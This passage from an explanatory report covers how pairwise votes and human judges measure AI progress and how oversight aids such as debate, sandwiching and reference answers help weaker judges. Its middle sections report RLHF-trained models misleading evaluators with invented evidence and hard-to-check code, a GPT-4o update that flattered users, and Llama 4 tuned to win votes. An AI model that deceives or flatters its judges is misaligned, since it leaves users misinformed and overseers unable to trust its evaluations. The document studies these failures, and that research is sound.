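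Rising standards explain much less of the gap between models in a pairwise vote, but they can shrink it slightly. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes in which voters pick a winner. If voters pick a winner 70% of the time and the remaining votes count as half a win for each model, the stronger model's win rate is 61.7%. If they pick a winner only 56% of the time, a drop about as large as the one in 2024, its win rate falls to 59.3%. Its margin above 50% shrinks by a fifth, even though voters are no worse at choosing the better answer.

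The votes can't show whether people raised their standards or read answers more closely and found more faults. If people had mainly become better at spotting errors, one might expect the stronger model to win a growing share of the votes that named a winner, because it presumably makes fewer errors. That share stayed level in 2024, so higher standards seem the more likely cause. But it would also have stayed level if closer reading had exposed as many faults in one model's answers as in the other's. Chen and colleagues' data end in August 2024, before most of the models in the Arena Expert analysis existed.

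Some voters may see all the relevant differences and still prefer the older model's manner. Adjusting for length and layout can change a ranking considerably. In RSI Arena, it nearly eliminated NVIDIA's lead. Developers can also tune a model to voters' tastes, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4 that LMArena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

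The votes on greetings are a simple way to test for such tastes. If voters choose arbitrarily, as Jung and colleagues suspect, every model should win about half of these votes. If some models consistently won more, voters would be responding to tone, because greetings contain almost nothing else to judge. Taste could also explain some of the difference between general and expert prompts, since people who ask specialist questions may prefer a drier style.

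A new model may really be only a little better than the last one. The average rating of the models on Arena rose by 245 points over the 15 months that Chen and colleagues studied, or about 16 points a month. At that rate, a model would lead one from three months earlier by about 49 points and win about 57% of comparisons with it. Users who switched to every new model might never notice a large jump, even while the models were improving quickly.

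The same figures show that the public noticed a lot of progress over the whole period, since the ratings come from its votes. A weak judge ceiling didn't prevent voters from separating the models of 2024 from those of 2023. But many of those earlier models had obvious faults, and the best models of 2026 are likely to make fewer obvious mistakes. Small gains also can't explain why the voters and the Berkeley students differed, since both groups were judging the same two models.

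### Isolating the judge's knowledge

A better test would show the same answers to people with different training. Suppose laypeople compared Opus 4.5's and Grok 4.1's answers to the expert prompts. If they also chose Opus about 65% of the time, the harder prompts would explain why its lead grew. If they split evenly, either the experts' knowledge or their taste would explain it. Experts could also judge the answers to the general prompts. If they too found the two models equal, the general voters probably missed nothing important.

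Researchers could then separate the effects of knowledge and taste by giving the laypeople the missing facts and asking them to vote again. Some might switch their votes only because they guessed what the researchers wanted, so a control group should receive true but unimportant facts about the same answers.

The check on 160 comparisons came close to the first part of this design, but the students could use search engines and were told to verify facts, and the models were very unequal. Repeating it with two closely matched models, and giving voters and experts the same time and tools, would be much more informative.

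Most experts are laypeople outside their own field, so another approach would be to have doctors and lawyers judge the same set of medical and legal answers. If doctors saw the larger gap between two models in medicine and lawyers saw the larger gap in law, neither the difficulty of the questions nor a general tendency of one profession to be stricter could explain the result. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, has linked 108,176 prompts from its comparison site to users' professions. These records could help, but doctors probably ask harder medical questions than lawyers do, so researchers would still need to show both groups the same answers.

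Arena's data could provide a direct estimate of judge accuracy. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, for which it labelled more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons. Where only one answer contains a false claim, the share of voters who chose the other answer would approximate q. If voters avoided false claims about everyday matters much more often than equally serious false claims about medicine or tax law, the most likely reason would be a lack of knowledge.

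Arena's ordinary leaderboard doesn't include a correction for factual accuracy, but users can switch one on. Accuracy then counts for 25% of the ranking by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible online sources. The correction therefore doesn't cover omissions, such as a missing warning about a drug.

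## Training that rewards what convinces the judge

A weak judge can understate a model's progress. If developers use that judge's ratings to train the model with RLHF, the model can also learn to win approval by making errors that the judge doesn't notice.

### How a judge's blind spots enter a model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards, or scores, that an answer can receive. The oracle reward measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. The human reward is the rating given by a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward, usually produced by a reward model, and is used because people can't rate every answer a model produces during training. Training raises the training reward directly, but it raises the oracle reward only to the extent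 that raters, and the reward model that imitates them, can recognise correct answers.

An example with invented numbers shows where this leads. Suppose that out of every 100 answers, a model gets 60 right, makes an obvious error in 20 and makes a subtle error in 20. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. Training can improve an answer's chance of approval in several ways:

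| Change to an answer | Approval before | Approval after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious error becomes a right answer | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Obvious error becomes a subtle error | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Subtle error becomes a right answer | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

Correcting errors that raters catch raises the model's approval a lot, but disguising those errors raises it almost as much. Correcting errors that raters miss raises it only a little. If all 20 obvious errors become right answers, approval rises from 72% to 88%. If they all become subtle errors, it rises to 86%. A developer who looked only at approval could hardly tell these outcomes apart, although the model is right 80% of the time in the first case and still only 60% in the second.

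In both cases, the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, rises from 45% to 80%, because only subtle errors remain. This also lowers the judge's accuracy, q. Let t be the share of right answers that a judge approves, and f the false approval rate. If the judge picks whichever answer they would have approved on its own, and flips a coin when they would have approved both or neither, then

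q = 1/2 + (t − f)/2

In the example, q falls from 0.725 to 0.55. The same real improvement between two models with this mix of errors would then produce less than a quarter of the earlier preference margin, even if training has made the model more accurate.

### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small even for 2024. One, built on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other, built on DeepSeek-Coder, solved programming problems. Both tasks had an independent standard of correctness. Several people working without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

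For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, their evaluators mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. The evaluators' verdicts correlated only slightly better with each other, at 0.63.

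The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programming evaluators were computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per dataset, they judged answers that the models gave before and after RLHF. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

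| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates rose because the wrong answers had become more convincing, not because the remaining questions were harder to judge.

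These evaluators judged one answer at a time, but their approval rates can be used to estimate the result of a pairwise test. Suppose they had chosen the program they approved when they approved only one, and flipped a coin otherwise. The model trained on the two easiest tests would then have beaten its earlier self about 57% of the time, a lead of 50 rating points, with almost no gain in correctness. A typical model on Arena had about the same lead over one from three months earlier. The rise in false approvals also implies that the evaluators became less accurate. Assuming they approved 80% of correct programs throughout, their q would have fallen from about 0.75 to 0.66, which would shrink the measured margin between two equally deceptive models by more than a third.

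The evaluators seem to have checked the trained model's answers as carefully as the original's. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for most evaluators: 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten students.

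The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. The original reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which was easy to catch. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

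The original programming model often made errors that the students knew to look for, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these. Its faulty programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which made them harder for students to follow. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the mistake.

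As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their false approval rates rose much less. The programming evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched how often they were right more closely. The reading evaluators often chose "unsure", because that model had not been trained to explain itself well. So a model can become more accurate without receiving much more approval, which is the reverse of what happened when training rewarded convincing the judge.

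### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading experiment and concluded that major bugs might account for much of the result. The human evaluators could consult the passage, but neither reward model had access to it. With only a question, two options and an argument as input, a reward model cannot check the argument, so it can reward little except how plausible the argument sounds.

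The model in training also lacked information. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), but the code cut each one off after about 480. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of them didn't contain enough to determine the right answer. So the model in training could rarely learn to be right. In their reruns of the original setup, it learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

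Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. (The training curves in their appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%, and they don't explain the difference.) When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so it seems to be fragile.

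According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were intrinsic to the design, since human raters also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this, which is not quite right. A table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But a reader could easily miss this, and the paper doesn't disclose how severely the code shortened the passages.

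The criticism greatly weakens the reading experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a competent developer would try to give both models the text the questions are about. The experiment is still useful evidence about the extreme case of a judge who knows nothing and can only react to how an argument sounds. Training against that judge produced arguments that also misled people who had the passage in front of them. The repaired experiment suggests that training can reward accuracy when the judge has the relevant evidence and the model can find the answer. It changed both conditions at once, so it can't show how much the judge's information alone mattered.

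Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their result doesn't rule out that people also became worse at spotting the repaired model's remaining errors. The false approval rate can rise while a model becomes more accurate, as the invented example shows.

They didn't retrain the programming model either, but they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that the students struggled to read. This makes the programming result less certain, but the flaw is much smaller than in the reading task. The reward for passing two easy tests was designed to imitate what the students did, and the paper describes it openly.

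Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed products. They question how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but unlike Wen and colleagues' study, the paper doesn't measure whether evaluators became worse at recognising wrong answers.

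How much of this applies to the leading models of 2026 is uncertain. More capable models can find the right answer more often, so they have less need to make a wrong one convincing, but they are probably also better at doing so. Their developers don't rely on approval alone. OpenAI, for example, describes a mix of reward signals that includes whether answers are correct and safe as well as whether users like them.

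### Llama 4 and the Arena leaderboard

Meta's Llama 4 is a public example of a developer tuning a model to win votes. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison quotes, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". Testers then noticed that this wasn't the version people could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had labelled the Arena version as optimised for "conversationality", and that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models.

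LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement, reproduced by Willison, that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review, promised to add the downloadable version to the rankings, and changed its rules. In those contests, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version ranked only 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

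Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. The episode shows that an experimental version tuned for conversation could rank far above the downloadable one with voters, and that some of the differences between them were visible without subject knowledge. It doesn't establish that the experimental version was less accurate, since nobody seems to have had experts compare the two.

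A developer can also optimise for voters without training on their votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the most popular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Arena before Llama 4's release. Arena didn't require Meta to publish every version's score. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, so they had both an interest in the matter and direct experience of it.

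Part of the advantage from picking the best score is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would overstate the quality of the version that received it by about 20 points on average. (The paper's simulations assume versions of differing quality, but their reported results are inconsistent, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 from twenty in another.) New votes after a launch should gradually correct for luck, but not for an advantage that came from a style voters like, because new voters would probably like it too.

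Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same amount of text but with different shares of Arena conversations. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
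|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, where a model does well on material like its training data without improving more generally. That is plausible, but the model may also have become more useful for the kinds of request Arena's users make, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure. The judge was an AI, and no one checked whether the preferred answers were more accurate, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the answers got better or just more appealing.

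Arena's prompts also repeat more often than they do in its published data. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from the prompts Arena sent to Cohere's models shrank the collection by about 20% on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena removes duplicates before it publishes data, which may be why Lee found so few. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's, and can improve its rating partly by preparing for them.

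### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't publish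 an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

Before the launch, OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery. The main warning came from its expert testers, employees who spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify the problem as flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

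The case resembles the weak-judge problem, but lack of subject knowledge wasn't the only cause. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound may not know enough to see that the model's praise is unfounded. Another user may recognise the flattery and enjoy it anyway. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases, and the user gives it before acting on the advice and seeing the consequences. The testers also had a different advantage from a doctor judging medical answers. They knew how the model was supposed to behave and had used earlier versions enough to notice a change.

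Their judgment was still hard to use. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to explain what is wrong with one, and that relying on a sense that something is off feels risky when the measurements look good. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests are favourable. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its review process, so that the next decision wouldn't depend on someone being able to explain a vague suspicion.

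## Aids that let a weaker judge see more

If a judge's limited knowledge hides part of the difference between two models, helping the judge should reveal more of it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same pairs of answers with and without help and comparing the preference margins. If the margin grows with help, the judge's limited knowledge was probably hiding some of the difference; if it doesn't, either the models are that close or the help didn't work. Läubli and colleagues ran a small version of this test with translators, who preferred the human translation when they saw a whole article but not when they saw one sentence.

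The test also needs a standard of correctness, because an assistant that favours long answers could widen the margin by moving votes towards one model without helping anyone recognise a correct answer. The standard can come from experts or from questions with known answers.

### Non-experts scored against experts

Cotra (2021) proposed a test design called "sandwiching" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people who are fluent in English or French but barely know the other language have to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could. The help might be a model that explains technical terms, or a way of splitting the problem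 among many people.

The weaker group can't use any input from the experts, including their existing writing. The experts only score the result at the end. This rule is strict because the design is practice for supervising models that know more than any expert, when there will be no one to ask.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. The researchers used published answers in place of the experts.

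| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest method | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants did better with the model than they or the model did alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers. Individually, they closed a little over half of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the experts' on MMLU, and a little under two-thirds on QuALITY.

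They were answering questions, not comparing two answers, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer matches the one they would have given, and flips a coin if neither does. If the judge is right with probability p, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, then

q = p + (1 − p)/3

On MMLU, the help would raise q from about 0.71 to 0.84, and on QuALITY from 0.66 to 0.85. In the earlier example, where the new model is right 90% of the time and the old one 60%, the new model's win rate would rise to 60% with either group of participants, from 56% on MMLU and 55% on QuALITY. A perfect judge would give it 65%. The real gain could be smaller, because an assistant may make the same mistakes as the models it helps judge.

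The help also made participants more confident, sometimes too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, moving them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, 84 of the MMLU answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

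There were only ten participants, and the researchers excluded one from each task because they scored higher without help (84% and 89%) than the model's best results. The design requires the model to know more than the participants, but excluding these two made it harder to see cases where help makes no difference. The others learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of using the assistant worked. A judge assessing a new model on open questions doesn't get that feedback.

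Researchers have since applied the design to less clearly defined tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model. It measures an aid by how close a non-expert supervising the model with it comes to the result an expert would get. This is a harder test than a multiple-choice question, because the non-expert may be unable to say exactly what they want, let alone check whether they got it.

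Help may not fully replace expertise. A business owner who knows nothing about contracts can hire a good lawyer, but an owner who also knows the law will usually get a better contract, because they know which of their wishes they need to tell the lawyer. People haven't fully solved this problem despite having had centuries to do so. An aid can still widen the measured gap without making a lay judge as good as an expert.

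### Critiques and debate

In the simplest kind of critique, a model reads an answer and points out possible flaws. The judge then decides whether each flaw is real, which may be much easier than finding it. A layperson comparing the two diets for pancreatic cancer might never think about weight loss, but could look it up within minutes once a critic mentioned it.

Critiques can also make a judge worse. The previous section described a judge who approves 90% of right answers and 80% of subtly wrong ones. If that judge compares two answers by deciding which they would approve, their accuracy is 0.55. The table shows what several invented critics would do to this judge:

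| Answers the critic talks the judge out of approving | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Judge accuracy (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 0.55 |
| Half of the wrong ones | 90% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones | 72% | 40% | 0.66 |
| Half of both | 45% | 40% | 0.525 |

A critic that raises some false alarms still more than triples the margin this judge would measure. A critic that is equally persuasive about real and imaginary flaws halves the margin. To evaluate a critic, researchers therefore have to count both the errors it finds and the good answers it persuades people to reject.

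A 2021 study by Bansal and others, cited by Bowman and colleagues, found that simple explanations generally made people trust an AI system more than they should and made the person and system perform worse together. People also did worse when they saw the system's answer before trying the problem themselves. Some of Bowman and colleagues' own participants worked around this by asking the assistant for definitions and individual facts before the main question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence how they read everything else.

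In debate, two copies of a model defend different answers and take turns attacking each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. A false claim should be harder to defend when a rival with the same knowledge is looking for its weakest point. In the full version, developers train the models to win, so a model defending a wrong answer has an incentive to make the most convincing case it can, which makes debate a demanding test for the judge. In a related proposal called market-making, a single model keeps producing whatever argument would most change the judge's mind, until no argument changes it further. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that none of these proposals had yet been proven in experiments.

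A debate probably helps a lay judge more when it narrows the disagreement to a question the judge can answer. A debate about diet might narrow to whether the patient has been losing weight, which the patient can check with a scale. If it narrows instead to whether a trial of 60 patients is strong enough evidence to override a guideline, a lay judge, like Goldman's novice, is again left comparing how the two sides sound.

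The assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiments could persuade unsure people of false answers about as easily as true ones, but it had no opponent. A fair test of debate would use the same questions and judges, give some judges one advocate and others two, and compare how often each group chose the correct answer.

### Answers that are easier to check

A developer can also change the answer so that the judge can check more of it with the knowledge they already have. Bowman and colleagues' participants found a way to do this on the story questions. They asked the assistant for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, then searched for it. Even a paraphrase was useful if it mentioned a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for. Someone who hadn't read the story could then check the evidence in a few seconds.

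The method worked less well for questions of interpretation. Participants found that the assistant was more likely to invent things or rely on very weak evidence when they asked about a story's message. A quotation can show that the story contains certain words, but it can't settle what the message is, because a different passage might support the opposite reading.

Training can also make answers harder to check, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where it produced tangled programs. In a pairwise vote, the better program could lose because it is clearly written and its mistakes are easier to find.

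A developer who knows which answers are right could encourage checkable answers by rewarding the model for explanations that lead the judge to approve right answers and reject wrong ones. This training would try to widen the difference between the two approval rates in the table of critics instead of raising both. It needs questions with known answers, and the developer would hope that the model keeps writing clearly when nobody knows the answer.

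Checkability is also an imperfect measure of quality. If one model supports its advice with quotations and another gives better advice based on experience that is hard to document, a lay judge may prefer the first. The judge would make fewer errors, but those errors would favour the answers that are easiest to verify.

### Reference material

Documents that contain the relevant facts can also help judges. The clearest comparison, in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026), used an AI judge. Thirty cybersecurity experts wrote 115 open-ended questions on subjects such as network security and the risks of particular computer commands, and OpenAI's o3 model compared pairs of answers. Its verdicts matched the experts' preferences in 80% of cases without documents, and in over 90% when it received a carefully chosen set containing everything needed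 to answer the question.

If we treat the experts' preferences as correct, q rose from 0.8 to at least 0.9, so the judge would measure at least a third more of any real difference in accuracy. In the worked example, the new model's win rate would rise from 59% to 62%. But Levi and colleagues gave the judge the documents when it compared their own models with others, so the published comparison doesn't show how much smaller the lead would have looked without the documents. All the researchers work at IBM, which developed the winning models.

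Telling an AI judge to act as an expert doesn't give it any facts about the subject, and seems to help much less. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an AI judge's overall preferences with those of specialists and found 64% agreement in dietetics and 60% in mental health. The specialists agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Telling the judge to act as an expert improved its agreement by 4%, but on some narrower questions it lowered agreement, such as from 70% to 40% for clarity in mental health. The studies used different models and subjects, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

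In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2026), experts marked 1,200 answers from various models as correct or incorrect, on finance questions and a difficult part of MT-Bench. Without a reference answer, AI judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges a correct answer written by an expert removed most of this problem.

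The questions ranged from definitions to worked problems. In one, Bob wants to maximise his tax refund and plans to claim the standard deduction. All three expert labels for GPT-4o's answer were "incorrect". A judge that would have made the same mistake has no reason to object to it. The experts weren't always certain. On a question about how to compute the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio, one expert labelled GPT-4o's answer incorrect and two chose "not sure".

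This is almost a pure judge ceiling. Suppose an AI judge can answer exactly the same 60% of questions as the old model and guesses on the rest. A new model answers those questions and another 30%. The judge guesses on all of the additional questions, so the new model's win rate is 50%, the same as if it had answered everything correctly. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the old model, it may even prefer the old model's wrong answers to the new model's right ones. With a correct reference answer for every question, the same judge could give the new model its full win rate of 65%.

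Reference material can help people in the same way. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers rated AI answers to questions about legislation. They had the official answer and the relevant legal documents for each question, which, according to the paper, made reliable evaluation possible without specialised legal expertise. Their ratings agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but because they used the same official answers, they would have agreed even where those answers were wrong. Neither rated any answers without this material.

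An AI judge accepted 62% of GPT-4o's answers, while the human raters accepted 72%, mainly because the judge rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts but not very specific. So a reference doesn't determine how complete an answer has to be. If one model usually gives shorter answers than another, that alone could change the measured gap between them.

These aids wouldn't be allowed in Cotra's design, because experts wrote the reference answers and chose the documents. The aids show that missing information was limiting the judge, which is the relevant question for measured progress, but they don't show how to judge answers that no expert could have written. Statistical methods can't do much to reduce the need for experts either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting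 its bias can cut the number of true labels required by more than half. If an evaluation would need 1,000 expert labels without the AI judge, it still needs at least 500 with it.

### When help changes mostly the wording

Help can make a judge sound more expert without making them more accurate. *Diptych* (Zhong, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that helps musicians compare a track with a professional recording. The system measures 59 features of each track, such as loudness and tempo, and a language model describes the differences. Twelve musicians first listened without the system and wrote down what they heard. They then used it and could keep, change or withdraw each judgment, or add new ones. Two experts rated every judgment without knowing whether the musician made it before or after using the system.

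After using the system, the musicians often gave longer and more technical judgments that mentioned stereo width, compression or beats per minute. But both experts fully supported 24 of the 38 directly comparable judgments before the musicians used the system, and 23 afterwards. The musicians became more confident in 15 of the 35 judgments with complete confidence ratings, and less confident in only three. One musician's confidence that a track changed key rose from 75 to 96, although one expert thought the claim was wrong and the other only partly supported it.

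With the system, seven musicians added a total of ten differences they hadn't recorded before. Both experts at least partly supported nine of these, but both fully supported only four, a lower proportion than among the original judgments. Everyone listened without the system first, and no group simply listened a second time, so the musicians might have noticed some of these differences anyway.

The study is too small to show that the system had no effect on accuracy, and its users were musicians with at least a year's experience, not lay judges. Because the language model received measurements instead of the music itself, it sometimes described things that weren't there. It also used equally confident language for well-measured and poorly measured features. One participant reported that it had described a singer in an instrumental track, but still gave the system its highest score for ease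 of use.

Zhong and colleagues found that people valued the features that directed them to a passage, such as section markers and a button for switching between tracks. These features, like the quotations in the story task, are useful as long as they lead to the right place, and the user can then judge what is there. A written verdict, however, is useful only if it is correct or the user can tell when it isn't.

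For a pairwise vote, this suggests checking whether an aid changes which answer people choose, not whether they give better reasons. With an aid, a judge who used to write "this one feels more complete" may write a paragraph about drug interactions and still pick the same wrong answers, and readers of that paragraph will be less likely to suspect the mistake.

### Tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, a machine can take over the checking entirely. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go and probably makes moves that even top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. The rules of Go determine who won, so nobody has to judge the moves. A beginner who knows nothing about strategy can let two programs play each other and count the wins, which measures the gap between them far better than any human player could by judging their moves.

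Automated tests do something similar for software. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and anyone can see whether it passed. The judge no longer has to read the code, but someone has to decide what to test. Suppose a fault affects 1% of possible inputs, and the tests use inputs chosen at random. The chance that k tests all miss it is

0.99^k

If a program fails on 1% of inputs, three random tests will miss the fault 97% of the time, 34 will miss it 71% of the time, and about 300 will miss it 5% of the time. A programmer who knows where faults tend to occur, such as with empty lists or very large numbers, may find it with three well-chosen tests. Expertise therefore still matters when a judge can run tests, because it helps them choose the inputs.

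More tests don't help with requirements that nobody thought of. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of names, and tests only whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, however many lists the user tries. The tests also need to check that no names are missing. This omission is easy to see, but a user who orders a payroll system may not know which tax rules it should follow.

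A formal proof checker removes the uncertainty about untested inputs. The author writes a proof in a precise language, and the checker uses fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps or accepted assumptions. A correctly working checker will reject a proof if a single step fails, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines that no person has read. The false approval rate for the statement as written is practically zero, whether the author is a student or a model that knows more mathematics than the judge.

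The judge still has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. A proof checker would accept a proof that a program always produces a list in alphabetical order even if the program returns only empty lists, because an empty list counts as ordered. The same problem arises in mathematics when a definition leaves out the difficult cases, or when an assumption can never be true, since any conclusion follows from such an assumption. If 10% of a model's formal statements differ in some important way from the original problem and the judge catches half of them, about 5% of the proofs the judge accepts will prove the wrong thing, even though every proof is valid.

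Reading a statement is usually much less work than following its proof, so a judge who understands the subject gains a lot from having to read only the statement. A lay judge may gain less. Most people could confirm that a sorted list should contain the same names as the original, but few could tell whether a page of formal definitions correctly expresses a conjecture in geometry.

The same change is happening in everyday programming. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* observes that reviewing a lot of code takes substantial expertise, and that ordinary bugs can easily hide whether the model understood what the user wanted. Tests can find many of those bugs, but they don't show users what they forgot to ask for. This may partly explain why votes are often close even on sites where people can run the programs they are judging.

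Medical advice rarely allows this kind of check. A program could confirm that a diet has enough calories and stays within a fat limit, but someone has to know that, for a patient with pancreatic cancer, the calories matter and the fat limit may do harm.

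## The limits of experts, answer keys and AI judges

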